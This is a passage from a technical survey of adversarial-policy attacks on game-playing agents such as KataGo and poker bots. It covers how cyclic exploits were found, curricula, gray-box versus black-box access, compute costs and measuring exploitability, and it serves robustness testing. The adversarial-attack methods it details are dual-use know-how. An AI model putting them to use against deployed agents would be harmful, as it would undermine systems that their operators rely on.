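A team that had tried only the win-or-lose reward in Sumo Humans would have recorded 0.37 and might have called the victim fairly robust, even though its weaknesses were the same in every column. However, a reward for staying upright and controlling the ring may also produce a better wrestler, so part of the increase could come from ordinary skill. The motorway result is weaker evidence of a flaw in the victim, because a determined driver can cause trouble even for a perfect one.

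The plain reward also gave very different results in You Shall Not Pass, with 51% here and 86% in the original experiments. The two teams may have used different victims or training settings, but the 35-point gap shows that a single low figure from this method should count for little.

In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect with attackers that were not opponents. Their adversaries were bystanders in the strategy game StarCraft II and in a driving simulator, and could affect the victims only through the shared surroundings. The adversaries could not see the victims' rewards or the whole map. The researchers therefore rewarded them for signs that the victims were failing, such as taking damage or being delayed in their task, and trained a network to estimate this reward from what the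 bystanders could see.

On one StarCraft map, the new reward cut the victims' win rate by an average of 80%, compared with 20% for a traditional reward. With two adversaries on the same map, training with the new reward took 2 million episodes instead of 18 million. On another map, each reward cut the win rate by 90%. Whether a search succeeds can depend on the reward, but almost any reasonable reward works against some victims.

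### How a search fails against a weak victim

PPO's formula shows why an adversary that never wins has so little to learn from. If it receives −1 in every episode, the second network soon learns to predict −1, so A = −1 − (−1) = 0 for every action, and PPO does not favor any action over another. Discounting may still leave a faint signal. In the robot experiments, each reward counted for 1% less per timestep of delay, so a late loss scored better than an early one. The adversary may therefore learn to lose slowly, which need not bring it closer to winning.

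Whether the adversary escapes depends on how often it wins with untrained play. For example, if episodes last 500 timesteps, 20 million timesteps of training contain 40,000 episodes. At a win rate of half a percent, the adversary gets about 200 early wins to learn from. At a win rate of one in a million, it has only a 4% chance of winning even once during training.

Go is close to the second case, because an untrained network almost always loses to a strong one. Wang and colleagues eased the problem by first training their adversary against early, weak versions of KataGo and moving to stronger ones as it improved. A black-box attacker could do the same, but only if the engine's developers publish earlier versions, as KataGo's do.

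An attack can also fail because the attacker plays too few games. The cyclic adversary learned from about a million games, which would take about 36 years at the pace of its public games on KGS, about 2,300 in a month. An attacker with a private copy of the engine can play much faster, but has to supply the compute for the victim's moves as well as its own. If the victim searches thousands of positions before each move, its search soon uses most of that compute.

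Even with plenty of games, the adversary may never try the right sequence of moves. The cyclic attack takes more than a hundred moves, and the reward comes only at the end, so partial progress is not rewarded unless it also wins games. If an exploit needs ten particular choices and an untrained policy makes each one with probability 1/20, it will play all ten about once in ten trillion games.

The opposite problem is that the adversary can settle too early on a strategy that wins only sometimes. Some versions of PPO give the adversary a small bonus for keeping its actions varied, but Gleave and colleagues set this bonus to zero. Without it, training does little to push the adversary to keep exploring once it has found such a strategy. Running the training from several random starting points helps, although all the runs still share the same reward and algorithm.

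### Scripted attacks on KataGo

Some attackers do not learn. Wang and colleagues wrote four simple programs and played them against KataGo. Random plays any legal move. Edge plays random moves as near to the edge of the board as it can, and Spiral works inwards from the edge in a fixed anticlockwise order. Mirror plays the opponent's last move reflected across the board's diagonal. If KataGo passes, each program also passes if it would win by ending the game then.

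Edge won 45% of its games as White against the 2022 version of KataGo playing without search. These wins depended on KataGo passing too early. The game ends when both players pass, and the computer rules the researchers used count even stones that a human would consider dead. White's compensation for moving second then usually decided the result. None of the programs did well once KataGo searched with at least four visits. An older KataGo network, from about a quarter of the way through training, lost every game to both Edge and Random when it played without search.

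The researchers then patched KataGo so that it could not pass until passing made no difference to the result. After that, Mirror was the only scripted attack that won any games, and it won only occasionally, even when the patched engine played without search. The cyclic adversary, which had gray-box access, won all 1,048 of its games against the same victim at the same setting.

The scripted results showed that the patch had fixed one flaw, though on their own they would have suggested that KataGo was now safe. Wang and colleagues had based the scripted programs on the play of a trained adversary that exploited early passing, so the programs tested for that flaw and hardly any other.

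The patch also made learning harder for a black-box attacker. An adversary that began with random moves could win against the older network from its first game if it passed at the right moment. Against the patched engine it would have almost no wins to learn from, so it might never find the more difficult exploit that works every time.

### Public play as an informal search

Between KataGo's release in 2019 and the attacks of 2022, many enthusiasts and professionals played against it and used it to analyse their games. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody exploited either flaw in that time. This amounts to a failed search by many people over about three years. Some had more than black-box access, since anyone could download the network and read the code. Players could also change their approach from game to game while the engine stayed the same.

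Public scrutiny did reveal other weaknesses in Go programs. They often misjudge ladders, in which one player chases a group diagonally across the board and the outcome depends on a stone far away, even though beginners learn to read ladders early. Programs also sometimes fail to detect that a very large group is about to lose its last liberty, and they mishandle certain complicated openings. KataGo's creator addressed these weaknesses by giving the network extra hand-coded information or adding positions to its training.

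Unlike these problems, the cyclic attack does not come up when people play normally. To find it by accident, a player would have to persist for a hundred moves with a plan that looks hopeless. A player who trusted KataGo's confident estimates would have resigned, and someone using KataGo to review the game would have seen nothing wrong until just before the capture.

The three years without a known exploit were therefore reasonable evidence that KataGo had no flaw that appears often in normal games, but poor evidence about flaws that appear only when someone plays badly on purpose. Human experts could carry out the attack by hand once they had seen it, so difficulty of execution also doesn't explain why players failed to find it. The number of games matters less here than what the players were trying to do, and a million people looking for good moves may be less likely to find such a flaw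 than one program rewarded only for beating KataGo.

### Learning a model of the victim from its play

A black-box attacker can use its games more efficiently by learning to predict the victim. Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022) point out in *Imitating Opponent to Win* that an adversary trained only on past games may do badly when play reaches an unfamiliar situation. They add an imitator, a network that learns to act like the victim and helps the adversary anticipate the victim's actions.

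The imitator trains against a second network, the discriminator, which examines an action and estimates the probability D that it came from the real victim. The imitator tries to make D high. In the early stages there is little of the victim's play to copy, so the researchers also train the imitator to resist the adversary. At each timestep it receives

log D(s, a) − r_α(s)

where s is the state, a is the imitator's action, and r_α is the adversary's reward. The first term rewards resemblance to the victim and the second rewards making the adversary do badly. The adversary thus practises against something like a stronger version of its target.

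This creates a moving target, because the situations in which the attacker sees the victim depend on how the adversary plays. Bui and colleagues prove that the problem fades as the adversary settles down. If the adversary changes from one policy to another, the change in the victim's expected reward is at most

[γ√(2 ln 2) / (1 − γ)] × H × √K

Here γ is the discount on future rewards, H is the largest absolute value of the victim's expected future reward in any state, and K measures how far apart the two policies are in the state where they differ most. For γ = 0.99, the factor in brackets is about 117, so the guarantee is informative only when the two policies are almost identical.

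In the same four robot games, Bui and colleagues report that their adversaries did significantly better than those from earlier methods. They count ties as successes along with wins, an easier standard than Gleave and colleagues used. The adversaries improved because they made better use of what the attacker could observe, without access to the inside of the victim's network. Victims retrained against the new adversaries also became more resistant to attacks from other methods.

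The same idea could turn the attack on KataGo into a black-box one. Wang and colleagues let their Go adversary query the victim's network during tree search, as did Timbers and colleagues, so neither experiment measures what an attacker could achieve from play alone. Wang and colleagues suggest replacing the victim's network with a predictor trained on its moves. They would initialise the predictor with the victim's weights, which requires white-box access, but note that initialising it randomly would make the attack black-box. They only propose this version, and expect it to need a very large number of games. Bui and colleagues used tens of millions of timesteps to imitate simulated robots, and a Go program is probably harder to imitate, although it helps that the attacker sees every move the victim makes.

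An attacker with more access to the victim usually needs less training. In the football experiment by Casper and colleagues, adversaries that could read the victim's activations needed about a tenth as much training as the black-box adversary. If a similar ratio held for Go, a black-box search that stopped after the amount of training a successful white-box search used would have done only about a tenth of the training it needed. The exact ratio may differ in other games, but a fair comparison between two failed searches has to consider both the attacker's access and the amount of training.

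### Attacks on what the victim sees

Many recent papers on "black-box attacks" against reinforcement learning agents study an attacker that edits the victim's input. In Go, this attacker would show the engine a false board. It does not have to reach a position by legal moves, so results about it do not carry over to an opponent that can only play moves.

"Black-box" also means something different in each of these papers. In *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, He, Yu and colleagues (2026) use it for an attacker who cannot inspect the victim but can train a substitute in the same environment and use it to design the attack. In *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) train an imitation of a whole team of agents and use its gradients to choose small changes to one agent's input. They call this setting strictly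 black-box, although their attacker records the agents' observations and actions and can take over an agent's actions during training, which an opponent in a game of Go could not do.

Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025), in *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give the attacker much less information. One of their attackers sees the agents' observations but not their actions. It learns to predict each agent's observation from those of its teammates, then makes small changes to the observations so that these predictions fail and the agents disagree about what is happening. Another attacker sees nothing and adds a fixed pattern that pushes each agent's input in a different direction. In several of the 22 tasks tested, the attacker that saw only observations did at least as well as one that imitated the agents, when both had 5,000 timesteps of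 data. However, these attackers never have to find a sequence of legal actions, so their success is weak evidence about how many games an opponent would need to find one.

The same distinction applies in Go. Wang and colleagues describe work by Lan and colleagues, who made KataGo play poorly at fewer than 50 visits by adding two carefully chosen moves to a position. KataGo's network also receives the recent moves as input, so the altered record implied that KataGo had just chosen a bad move itself, which an opponent cannot force it to do. Wang and colleagues also built a position by hand in which Black can win with the simple strategy of connecting its groups, but when KataGo plays itself from that position, Black loses 40% of the time. Both results reveal errors in KataGo's judgement, but they don't establish whether an opponent can lead it into such errors. An opponent's failure to do so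 in play would not show that the errors are absent.

### Calibrating a black-box search

KataGo's history supplies three positive controls for a black-box search, listed here from easiest to hardest, all playing without search.

| Victim | Attacks known to work |
|---|---|
| Older KataGo network | Random and Edge win every game |
| KataGo from 2022 | Edge wins 45% of games as White |
| KataGo from 2022 with the passing patch | Scripted attacks win almost nothing, but the cyclic adversary won all 1,048 games |

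A learner that cannot beat the older network probably has a bug. One that beats both unpatched versions but not the patched one can find flaws that show up close to random play, but has not been shown to find flaws that need a long plan. If it then fails against a new engine, that is some evidence that the engine has no flaws of the easier kind. A learner that beats all three versions without starting from the published cyclic adversary is much more capable, so its failure against a new engine is stronger evidence.

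Even then, the result applies only to attackers who play a similar number of games and have no better access. Someone with a copy of the engine can query its network and may succeed where play alone did not. A well-calibrated black-box failure is much more relevant when the owner keeps the engine private and offers it only through a server. An outsider who uses the same method and plays no more games is then unlikely to discover an exploit by playing against that engine, but could still use one learned on another engine.

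## Repeated gray-box searches against the same victim

Two attackers can use the same algorithm and have the same access to the victim but get very different results. The best evidence comes from Tseng and colleagues, who attacked v9, a hardened version of KataGo, with three different adversaries. Each had gray-box access and used adversarial Monte-Carlo tree search (A-MCTS), in which the victim's network predicts the victim's replies. The adversaries differed in their starting networks, practice opponents and training length.

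### Nine rounds of attack and defence

v9 came out of the team's nine-round arms race, a procedure they call iterated adversarial training. It began with the 2022 version of KataGo, v0, and the original cyclic adversary, a0. The first round produced v1, trained to beat a0, and then a1, trained to beat v1, and so on up to v9 and a9. No victim ever trained against a9, so v9 had practised only against a0 to a8.

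During each defence, KataGo played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The self-play was meant to preserve its ordinary strength, and it mostly did. At 4,096 visits, v9 was still far stronger than any human, although the 2022 network won 66% of the games between the two. Each time, KataGo with 256 visits per move soon beat the adversary it was training against in more than 95% of games, but it rarely reached 100%, and it kept losing when it had very little search.

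The attacks took much longer.

| Round | Training the victim (GPU-days) | Training the adversary (GPU-days) | Adversary's training steps (millions) | Most victim visits the adversary trained against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 150 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 253 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 213 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 983 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 535 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 228 | 16 |
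| 7 | 20 | 491 | 372 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 230 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 622 | 512 |
| Total | 282 | 5,114 | 3,587 | |

By the table's figures, the attacks used 18 times as much compute as the defences. The true ratio was higher, because a poor setting made the first attack use 703 GPU-days, and the table instead lists the team's estimate of what it would have used without that setting.

The last column roughly measures each adversary's progress. Each adversary trained against a curriculum of increasingly strong opponents and moved on only when it won a set share of its games, usually 75%. In most rounds the curriculum raised the victim's visit count step by step, so an adversary that never got past 16 visits had made little progress.

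All nine adversaries won by capturing a ring of stones, but they built it differently. For example, a2 placed a very large group inside the ring, while a7 and a8 relied on kos, in which the players can take single stones back and forth. Adversary a9 also began with kos, then dropped them for a small diamond of stones. The researchers say a person who knew how to beat one of these attacks would almost certainly know how to beat them all. KataGo's defences carried over much less well from one variation to the next.

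### Three adversaries against v9

The researchers wanted to test v9 against attackers that had played no part in the arms race. They trained two without access to v1 through v8.

The first, atari-adversary, started from an early version of the original cyclic adversary, saved after 164 GPU-days of training. That version could beat KataGo without search but had not yet settled on rings. Against v9 it learned to use rings anyway. It also left many of its own stones in atari, where the opponent can capture them on the next move. In a typical win, it threatens to cut v9's ring at a point where two pairs of stones face each other across a gap. Players call this shape a bamboo joint, and it is normally a safe connection. v9 defends the joint and loses the whole ring on the next move, though it could have saved the ring by capturing one of the stones in atari.

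The second, stall-adversary, started from the finished version of the original adversary. It passes on its first few moves. When the adversary plays Black, v9 could pass in reply and win immediately, but one of KataGo's settings prevents this. The researchers expect that with the setting off, training would have found another cyclic attack instead.

| Adversary | Starting network | Total compute, including the starting network | Win rate against v9 |
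|---|---|---|---|
| atari-adversary | Early version of the original cyclic adversary | 1,401 GPU-days | 81% at 512 visits, 4% at 4,096 |
| stall-adversary | Finished original cyclic adversary | 2,434 GPU-days | 91% at 512 visits, 5% at 4,096 |
| a9 | a8, the previous adversary in the arms race | 7,337 GPU-days | 59% at 4,096 visits, 42% at 65,536 |

The adversaries searched 600 positions per move, slightly more than v9 did at 512 visits, but they did not win just by reading further ahead. Even with no search of its own, atari-adversary won 13% of its games against v9 at 512 visits, and stall-adversary won as often with 64 visits as with 600.

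A tester who had trained only atari-adversary and stall-adversary would have reported that v9 was easy to beat at 512 visits but lost at most 5% of its games at 4,096, and that both attacks had stopped improving. The two attacks would also have seemed to confirm each other independently, because they came from different starting networks, used visibly different tactics and, as v9 searched more, lost effectiveness at almost the same rate. The tester would naturally have concluded that nine rounds of hardening plus a few thousand visits had made KataGo nearly safe.

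All of those measurements would have been accurate, but a9 won most of its games when v9 used 4,096 visits per move. It still won 42% at 65,536 visits, even though it had never trained against more than 512.

a9 did have advantages that an outside tester would lack. It had practised against eight earlier versions of the victim, and the training behind it used about five times as much compute as atari-adversary's. Its success therefore shows that v9 has a serious weakness at high visits, but does not show that someone starting with only v9 could find it for 1,400 GPU-days. On the other hand, a9's final round took 1,005 GPU-days, less than the roughly 1,240 that the researchers spent on atari-adversary after its starting point. With a8 as the starting network, one run of ordinary length was enough.

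Tseng and colleagues consider several explanations for why some attacks keep working at high visits. Successful runs may have used more compute. Training may also be path-dependent, so that the result depends on the starting network, the curriculum and chance. a9 descended from an adversary that already beat a strong, deeply searching KataGo, which may have steered it away from fragile tricks. But stall-adversary started from the same ancestor and failed. Another adversary, trained against one of KataGo's official networks, had a late starting point and a coarse curriculum much like stall-adversary's, yet it worked at high visits. The two runs used similar amounts of new training, 293 GPU-days for the success and 211 for the failure. The comparison is imperfect because the victims were different, but none of these explanations would have let the team predict which run would succeed.

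### The attackers that got stuck

Three adversaries in the arms race, a5, a6 and a8, did poorly against the victims they had trained to beat, at least when those victims used 16 visits or more. If the project had ended after round 5, 6 or 8, the latest victim would have looked like a successful defence.

Evidence that these three adversaries had only got stuck comes from a9, which later beat v5, v6 and v8, even at 4,096 visits. Its wins could not have come from old games kept in its training data, because each adversary's data from one round was gone by the end of the next. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the three were stuck in local optima, where training keeps refining a strategy that works somewhat instead of finding a very different one that would work better.

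Another possibility is that finding an attack on v5, v6 or v8 takes more training. The adversary's win rate climbed faster in round 9 than in those three rounds, as one would expect if v9 were the easier target. a9's success against v5 doesn't rule this out, because a9 had far more training than a5. Getting from a4 to a9 took 2,970 GPU-days, so an attacker starting from a4 needs at most that much training to beat v5, but this limit is more than three times what a5 received.

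The compute table helps a little in choosing between the two readings. The team stopped a6 and a8 after about 230 million steps each, partly because they no longer expected to reach high visit counts within their budget. Short training cannot fully explain these two failures, because a3 reached a 75% win rate in training against a victim with 256 visits with only 213 million steps. The a5 run was not short either, at 862 GPU-days. Either the later victims were harder to attack, the later adversaries started in bad places, or both.

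Either reading has much the same practical result for a tester. After 862 GPU-days of training had produced no strong attack on v5, such an attack still existed, and more training of the same kind would eventually produce it.

A stuck attacker also affects the next defence. *Keep on Going* (2025), a paper on training humanoid robots to withstand disturbances, calls this a "weak adversary dilemma". It explains that when the attacker's reward is just the opposite of the victim's, nothing guarantees that the attacker keeps improving, and the victim becomes too specialised in resisting a weak attack. The robot researchers gave their attacker a separate reward for causing safety failures. The Go team also doubted whether defending against the weak adversaries taught KataGo anything useful.

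### Failures caused by the set-up

Some searches fail for reasons mostly unrelated to the victim. In one run, Tseng and colleagues started an adversary from the 2022 KataGo network's weights and trained it to beat that network. Its win rate in training stayed flat for 50 million steps. They cannot rule out later improvement, but their other runs had all made clear progress by then.

This attacker had white-box access and began as a superhuman Go player. It may have failed because it had inherited the victim's blind spots. A network that rates large rings as safe is unlikely to try surrounding one. Wang and colleagues had started the original cyclic adversary from random weights, partly to encourage exploration, and an untrained network at least has no such misjudgment to unlearn.

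A curriculum that begins too hard can also stop an attack. In round 4, the adversary first trained against an unfinished version of v4 and then moved to the finished v4 at 64 visits, where it won 3% of its games and showed no sign of improving. The researchers trained it for longer against the unfinished version, but it still won only 5% against the finished one. Then they lowered v4 to 4 visits and raised the number gradually, and the adversary began to learn. They estimate that the detour wasted 420 GPU-days and 360 million steps. Another adversary made almost no progress when its victim went directly from 4 visits to 8, so they had to add one visit at a time.

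Anyone who had stopped round 4 at the 3% or 5% stage would have blamed the victim's strength, but the immediate problem was the order of the opponents. The order can also affect an attack that already works. When Wang and colleagues attacked a newer KataGo network, an adversary that first trained against a slightly older version won more often than one that started directly on the new network at one visit.

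A third kind of fault is harder to notice because training seems to go well. KataGo normally plays a little differently in training games than in matches. For instance, in matches it prefers moves whose value it can estimate with confidence, but it doesn't apply this rule in training and so plays somewhat worse. An adversary trained against this weaker version can do well in training but badly when tested against the match version.

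This happened in round 9. a9's win rate kept rising in training but not in evaluation games, so after 82 GPU-days the team changed the victim's settings to match those used in evaluation. When they attacked their transformer engine, they found a gap of about 14 percentage points between training and evaluation. After they corrected the settings and lowered the victim's visits from 1,024 back to 256, the adversary eventually succeeded. Without comparing training and evaluation results, a tester might conclude that a victim is robust when the adversary had trained against a victim with different settings.

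The starting network can also determine which flaw a successful search finds. Wang and colleagues trained one adversary from random weights against the version of KataGo with the passing patch, and it found the cyclic attack. Another, which started from an early KataGo network, found an exploit based on seki. A seki is a standoff in which groups of both colours share their last liberties, and whoever plays there first loses stones. Both players should leave it alone and pass once nothing else is worth playing.

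The patched KataGo was not allowed to pass in such positions, so it had to play into the seki. In one position the team examined, the unpatched engine passed and won by 8.5 points, while the patched engine gave up its stones and lost by 25.5. The seki adversary lost to the unpatched KataGo.

A tester who had seen only this second run would have concluded that the patch was at fault and that removing it would solve the problem, but the cyclic attack works with or without the patch. Both searches succeeded, yet either one alone would have given a misleading picture of the engine's flaws.

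### Plateaus and sudden gains

The original cyclic adversary is the best argument against stopping a run when the win rate is flat. It was consistently beating KataGo without search by about 220 million training steps, but it struggled against opponents with search until nearly 500 million of its 545 million steps, when its win rate against them rose sharply. The team had considered cancelling the run, but let it continue because they had idle GPUs.

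The jump appears later when measured in training steps than in compute. By the time it had used about a third of its total compute, the adversary was winning most of its games at 4,096 visits. Each of its last few million steps took more compute because its opponents searched up to 131,072 positions per move. A tester who fixes the number of training steps could therefore stop at a very different stage of the same attack than one who fixes the number of GPU-days.

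Wang and colleagues suggest that the wait was long because the adversary's traps were shallow at first. KataGo's last chance to save its stones came only a move or two before the capture, and an engine with enough search can detect a threat that close. The traps gradually became deeper, and the successful attacks at 4,096 visits seemed to need a gap of at least three moves between the last chance and the capture. The gap averaged 6.4 moves in 25 wins against KataGo at 1,600 visits and 8.4 moves in 25 wins at ten million visits, where it was never shorter than five.

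If this explanation is right, the win rate is a poor measure of the adversary's progress. An adversary that deepens its traps from one move to two has improved, but it still loses because a strong engine's search still finds them. The win rate rises only when the traps are too deep for that search, and then it can rise very quickly.

Other measurements can reveal progress earlier. The original adversary's losing margins gradually shrank before it began to win at 4,096 visits. A shrinking margin does not guarantee that an adversary will start winning, especially because it receives no reward for losing narrowly, but it is a reason to continue a run that looks stuck.

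Round 7 of the arms race is a smaller example. Tseng and colleagues had planned to stop training a7 at 200 million steps, but its win rate began to rise noticeably faster at 190 million, so they continued to 372 million. If the improvement had started slightly later, they would probably have recorded a fourth stuck adversary.

This makes it hard to interpret the plateaus at the end of the two new attacks on v9. atari-adversary improved fairly steadily and then stalled. The researchers say its curve is consistent with an attack that has reached its limit or one that is about to improve sharply, as the original did. They could not predict how much more compute it would need to win even 10% of games against v9 at 65,536 visits, or whether any amount would be enough. The version of stall-adversary they tested had trained against v9 for only 97 million steps, fewer than any adversary in the arms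 race. It had stopped improving by then, but the original adversary's plateau lasted far longer than that.

### How many runs, and how different

These records give a rough estimate of how likely a single run is to find a weakness that exists, though the estimate depends on how success is defined. Six of the nine rounds succeeded if the adversary had to beat its victim at 16 visits, but only rounds 1, 2, 3 and 9 did if it had to win 75% of its training games against a victim with 256 visits. Against v9, one of three adversaries won at least half its games at 4,096 visits. The other two, which started outside the arms race, did not come close.

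These samples are very small. Four successes in nine attempts are compatible with a true power anywhere from 14% to 79%, and that range assumes the attempts were independent. They were not, because each adversary started from the previous one. Still, the figures make it hard to argue that one run would usually find a high-visit attack if one existed. A power of one in three may be optimistic for an outsider attacking a hardened engine.

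If each run has a power of one in three, eight independent failures are needed to reach a combined power of 95%. If each run used as much compute as atari-adversary, the eight would use about 11,200 GPU-days, or 40% of all the compute behind v9. Few testers have that much compute, so they have a strong reason to make the runs as different from one another as possible.

Repeated searches should start from different networks, such as random weights, an early adversary without a fixed strategy, a finished adversary that already beats deeply searching engines, and perhaps an early version of the engine itself. Starting from an early engine version led to the seki exploit, and the finished adversary's lineage led to a9. The curriculum should also vary, with some runs training first on earlier versions of the victim, if available, and others starting directly against the finished one at very few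 visits. At least one run should continue well past the point where win rates rose sharply in earlier successful attacks, even if its own win rate is flat.

Even so, these runs might all miss the same flaw. The eleven adversaries trained against v1 to v9 had different starting points and curricula, and all of them captured rings. Rings may be by far the easiest weakness to exploit in this family of networks. Or the method may keep returning to what it found before, since ten of the eleven descended from an adversary that already used rings. The exception, atari-adversary, is some evidence for the first explanation. However, the team also trained the early network that atari-adversary started from against a different KataGo network, and this led to an exploit without rings, so the method can find other flaws.

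Testers could also search directly for a variety of weaknesses. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents MADRID, which looks for situations in which a trained agent fails. It uses a technique called quality-diversity, which keeps a collection of solutions that are both effective and different from one another, whereas an attack like the one on KataGo concentrates on a single strategy. MADRID also needs no training or tree search, so it takes much less compute. However, it finds situations in which the agent goes wrong without showing that an opponent could bring them about in play. In Go, a tester could use a varied collection of misjudged positions to choose what to attack next, then train adversaries to reach them by legal moves. Even if those runs failed, they would have tested attacks that the earlier runs had not tried.

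## Games in which the true exploitability can be computed

In Go, nobody knows how much better a perfect attacker would do than the adversaries that researchers have trained. In some smaller games, a computer can work out the best response exactly, so researchers can measure how far an attack falls short of it. Most of this work uses poker.

### Walking the game tree

The exact method works backwards from the ends of the game. Because the victim's strategy is fixed, the probability of each of its actions is known, and at each of the attacker's turns the program keeps the action with the highest average payoff. Hidden cards complicate this because the attacker must choose the same action throughout an information set, which is a group of positions that look the same to it.

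In an invented one-card game, each player puts one chip in the pot. The attacker always holds a queen, and the victim gets a king or a jack with equal probability. The victim can check, in which case the higher card wins the pot, or bet one more chip. If it bets, the attacker can call or fold. Suppose that the victim bets with every king and with half of its jacks. The attacker then faces a bet from a king in 1/2 of all hands and from a jack in 1/4. It cannot distinguish these cases, so each action gets a single total:

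call: 1/2 × (−2) + 1/4 × (+2) = −1/2

fold: 1/2 × (−1) + 1/4 × (−1) = −3/4

Calling is better. In the remaining quarter of hands, the victim checks a jack and the attacker wins one chip, so the best response earns −1/2 + 1/4 = −1/4 of a chip per hand. Under perfect play, the victim would bet with only a third of its jacks and the attacker would earn −1/3. The victim's exploitability is the difference, 1/12 of a chip. A search that found only the folding strategy would report −1/2, which is less than the attacker earns under perfect play and so gives no evidence about whether the victim is exploitable.

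The method needs only one pass through the game, but the game can be very large. Two-player limit Texas hold'em, in which bet sizes are fixed, has 9.17 × 10^17 states. At three billion states per second, a single pass would take ten years, according to Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*. They reduced this to 76 days of processor time, or just over a day on 72 processors. Their program searches a much smaller tree, which contains only what both players can see, and evaluates all of a player's possible hands together at each point. It also merges situations that differ only in the names of the suits. The result is still exact, apart from rounding.

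Poker researchers measure results in milli-big-blinds (mbb) per hand, or thousandths of the larger forced opening bet. A player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb per hand, and a strong professional aims to win at least 50. Johanson and colleagues computed the exploitability of seven programs from a 2010 competition. Hyperborean and PULPO had lost to the same opponent by only 3 and 9 mbb per hand, but their exploitabilities were 135 and 399. The researchers thought an adversary was unlikely to win as much as 135 from Hyperborean without knowing its complete strategy in advance. A black-box attack can therefore fail against a victim that a better-informed attacker would beat easily.

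Most of these programs learned by solving a simplified version of poker that groups similar hands together. Johanson and colleagues tracked exploitability during this training and found that it kept falling in the simplified game but soon began to rise slowly in real poker. An attacker confined to the simplified game would have found the victim steadily harder to beat even as it became more exploitable in real poker.

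Exact computation is infeasible in no-limit hold'em, where players can bet any number of their chips and there are more than 10^160 decision points. The method also needs the victim's action probabilities in every information set. *NashDreamer* (2026) gets them by querying a trained network at each one. With an engine that searches before every move, each query would require a full search.

### A learned attacker against known answers

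Timbers and colleagues designed approximate best response for games that are too large for the exact method. It combines a learning network with a tree search closely related to A-MCTS. Before each move, the attacker applies Bayes' rule to the victim's policy and past moves to compute the probability of each hidden hand. The search starts each round by drawing one of these hands. Within the tree, the attacker picks its own moves by a rule like KataGo's and takes the victim's moves from the victim's policy. The attacker's network evaluates the position where the round ends, and later trains on the results of the search and the game.

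The team first ran the attack on victims whose exact exploitability was known. The table gives the share of that exploitability that the attack recovered. The figures come from the 2022 version of the paper, which differs in places from the 2020 version.

| Victim | Game | Share of exact value |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | Leduc, a tiny form of poker | 98% |
| Random play | Goofspiel, a bidding game, with 4 to 6 cards | 95% to 97% |
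| Random play | Scotland Yard, a pursuit game, on small maps | 96% to 99% |
| Random play | Limit Texas hold'em | 90% |
| Always raises | Limit Texas hold'em | 89% |
| Always raises | No-limit hold'em with few bet sizes | At least 77% |
| Partly trained strategy | Goofspiel with 4 to 6 cards | 96% to 99.9% |
| Partly trained strategy | Scotland Yard on small maps | 95% to 99.9% |

In the small games, the attack missed at most about 5% of the true exploitability. The partly trained victims came from an algorithm that approaches perfect play, which the researchers stopped after ten rounds to leave something to exploit. They warn that as exploitability nears zero, a small absolute miss becomes a large percentage. The attack is therefore well calibrated for large flaws, but much less so for the small ones that a strong program might have.

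Two victims with nearly the same exploitability can also differ in how hard they are to exploit. In Leduc, a player that always folds has an exploitability of 1, and a strategy trained for seven rounds has an exploitability of 1.01. The attack needed more training to exploit the second, so a search that stopped early would have made the second look safer.

The team's Go experiments had no exact exploitability value for comparison. The victims were two AlphaZero-style agents that differed in how their value estimates were trained, and both used 800 visits per move. The attacker predicted their replies from their networks alone, without search. When it trained directly against the full-strength agents, it won roughly 20% of games against one and 40% against the other. The researchers then trained it against a victim with one visit and raised the number in steps to 800, which increased its win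 rates to around 90%, so the results of direct training were far below what the same method could achieve.

The curriculum results cast doubt on the conclusion Timbers and colleagues had drawn from the first two figures, that one agent was less exploitable than the other even though it won only 23% of its games against it. Both figures were lower bounds, and the curriculum showed that they were far too low.

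It is also unclear how strong these victims were. The team trained them with the published AlphaZero method, and the paper's main text compares them only with each other. The experiments generally used 100,000 training steps, while the original used 800,000. If the victims were also trained for only that long, they may have been considerably weaker than AlphaZero. The 90% result is therefore good evidence that the attack can work in Go, but weaker evidence that it works against superhuman play.

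### Looking one bet ahead

An older attack, local best response (LBR), needs no training. Lisý and Bowling (2016) introduced it in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*. LBR plays poker against the victim and chooses each action by a short calculation. It needs the probability that the victim would take each action with each hand the victim might hold, which amounts to gray-box access.

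A player can hold 1,326 different pairs of cards. LBR starts by treating every pair that its own cards allow as equally likely. After each action by the victim, it multiplies the probability of each pair by the chance that the victim would have acted that way with it, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. To evaluate a possible bet, LBR assumes that the victim will either fold at once or call, and that nobody will bet again. If there is no earlier bet to match, a bet of size b is worth

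f × pot + (1 − f) × [w × (pot + b) − (1 − w) × b]

where f is the probability that the victim folds and w is LBR's chance of winning against the hands that stay in. Suppose that the pot is 10, LBR considers a bet of 10, the victim would fold half the time, and LBR would beat 30% of the hands that call. The bet is worth 5 + 0.5 × (6 − 7) = 4.5. If LBR's overall chance of winning is 40%, checking is worth 4, so it bets.

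LBR's assumptions about the future are often wrong, but it always plays legal poker, so its average winnings are a lower bound on exploitability. Lisý and Bowling ran it against four leading no-limit programs, including the second- and third-placed entries in the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition. LBR won between 3,302 and 5,062 mbb per hand at its best settings. Each program would have lost less than a quarter as much by folding every hand. The top three entries in the competition had finished within 24 mbb per hand of each other.

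LBR's winnings depended heavily on its settings. When it could choose from 56 bet sizes in all four betting rounds, it won 763 mbb per hand from Slumbot, the second-placed program. When it had to check or call through the first two rounds, it won 3,763, about five times as much. The restriction helped because LBR bets as soon as a bet looks profitable, which makes the victim fold in pots that would have grown larger.

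LBR can miss the flaws of even a very bad poker player if the actions it may take are too restricted. A program that always calls has an exploitability of about 50 big blinds per hand. LBR won nothing from this program when LBR could only fold or call, 34 big blinds per hand when it could bet in every round, and 49 when it could bet only in the last two.

### DeepStack and the attack that lost

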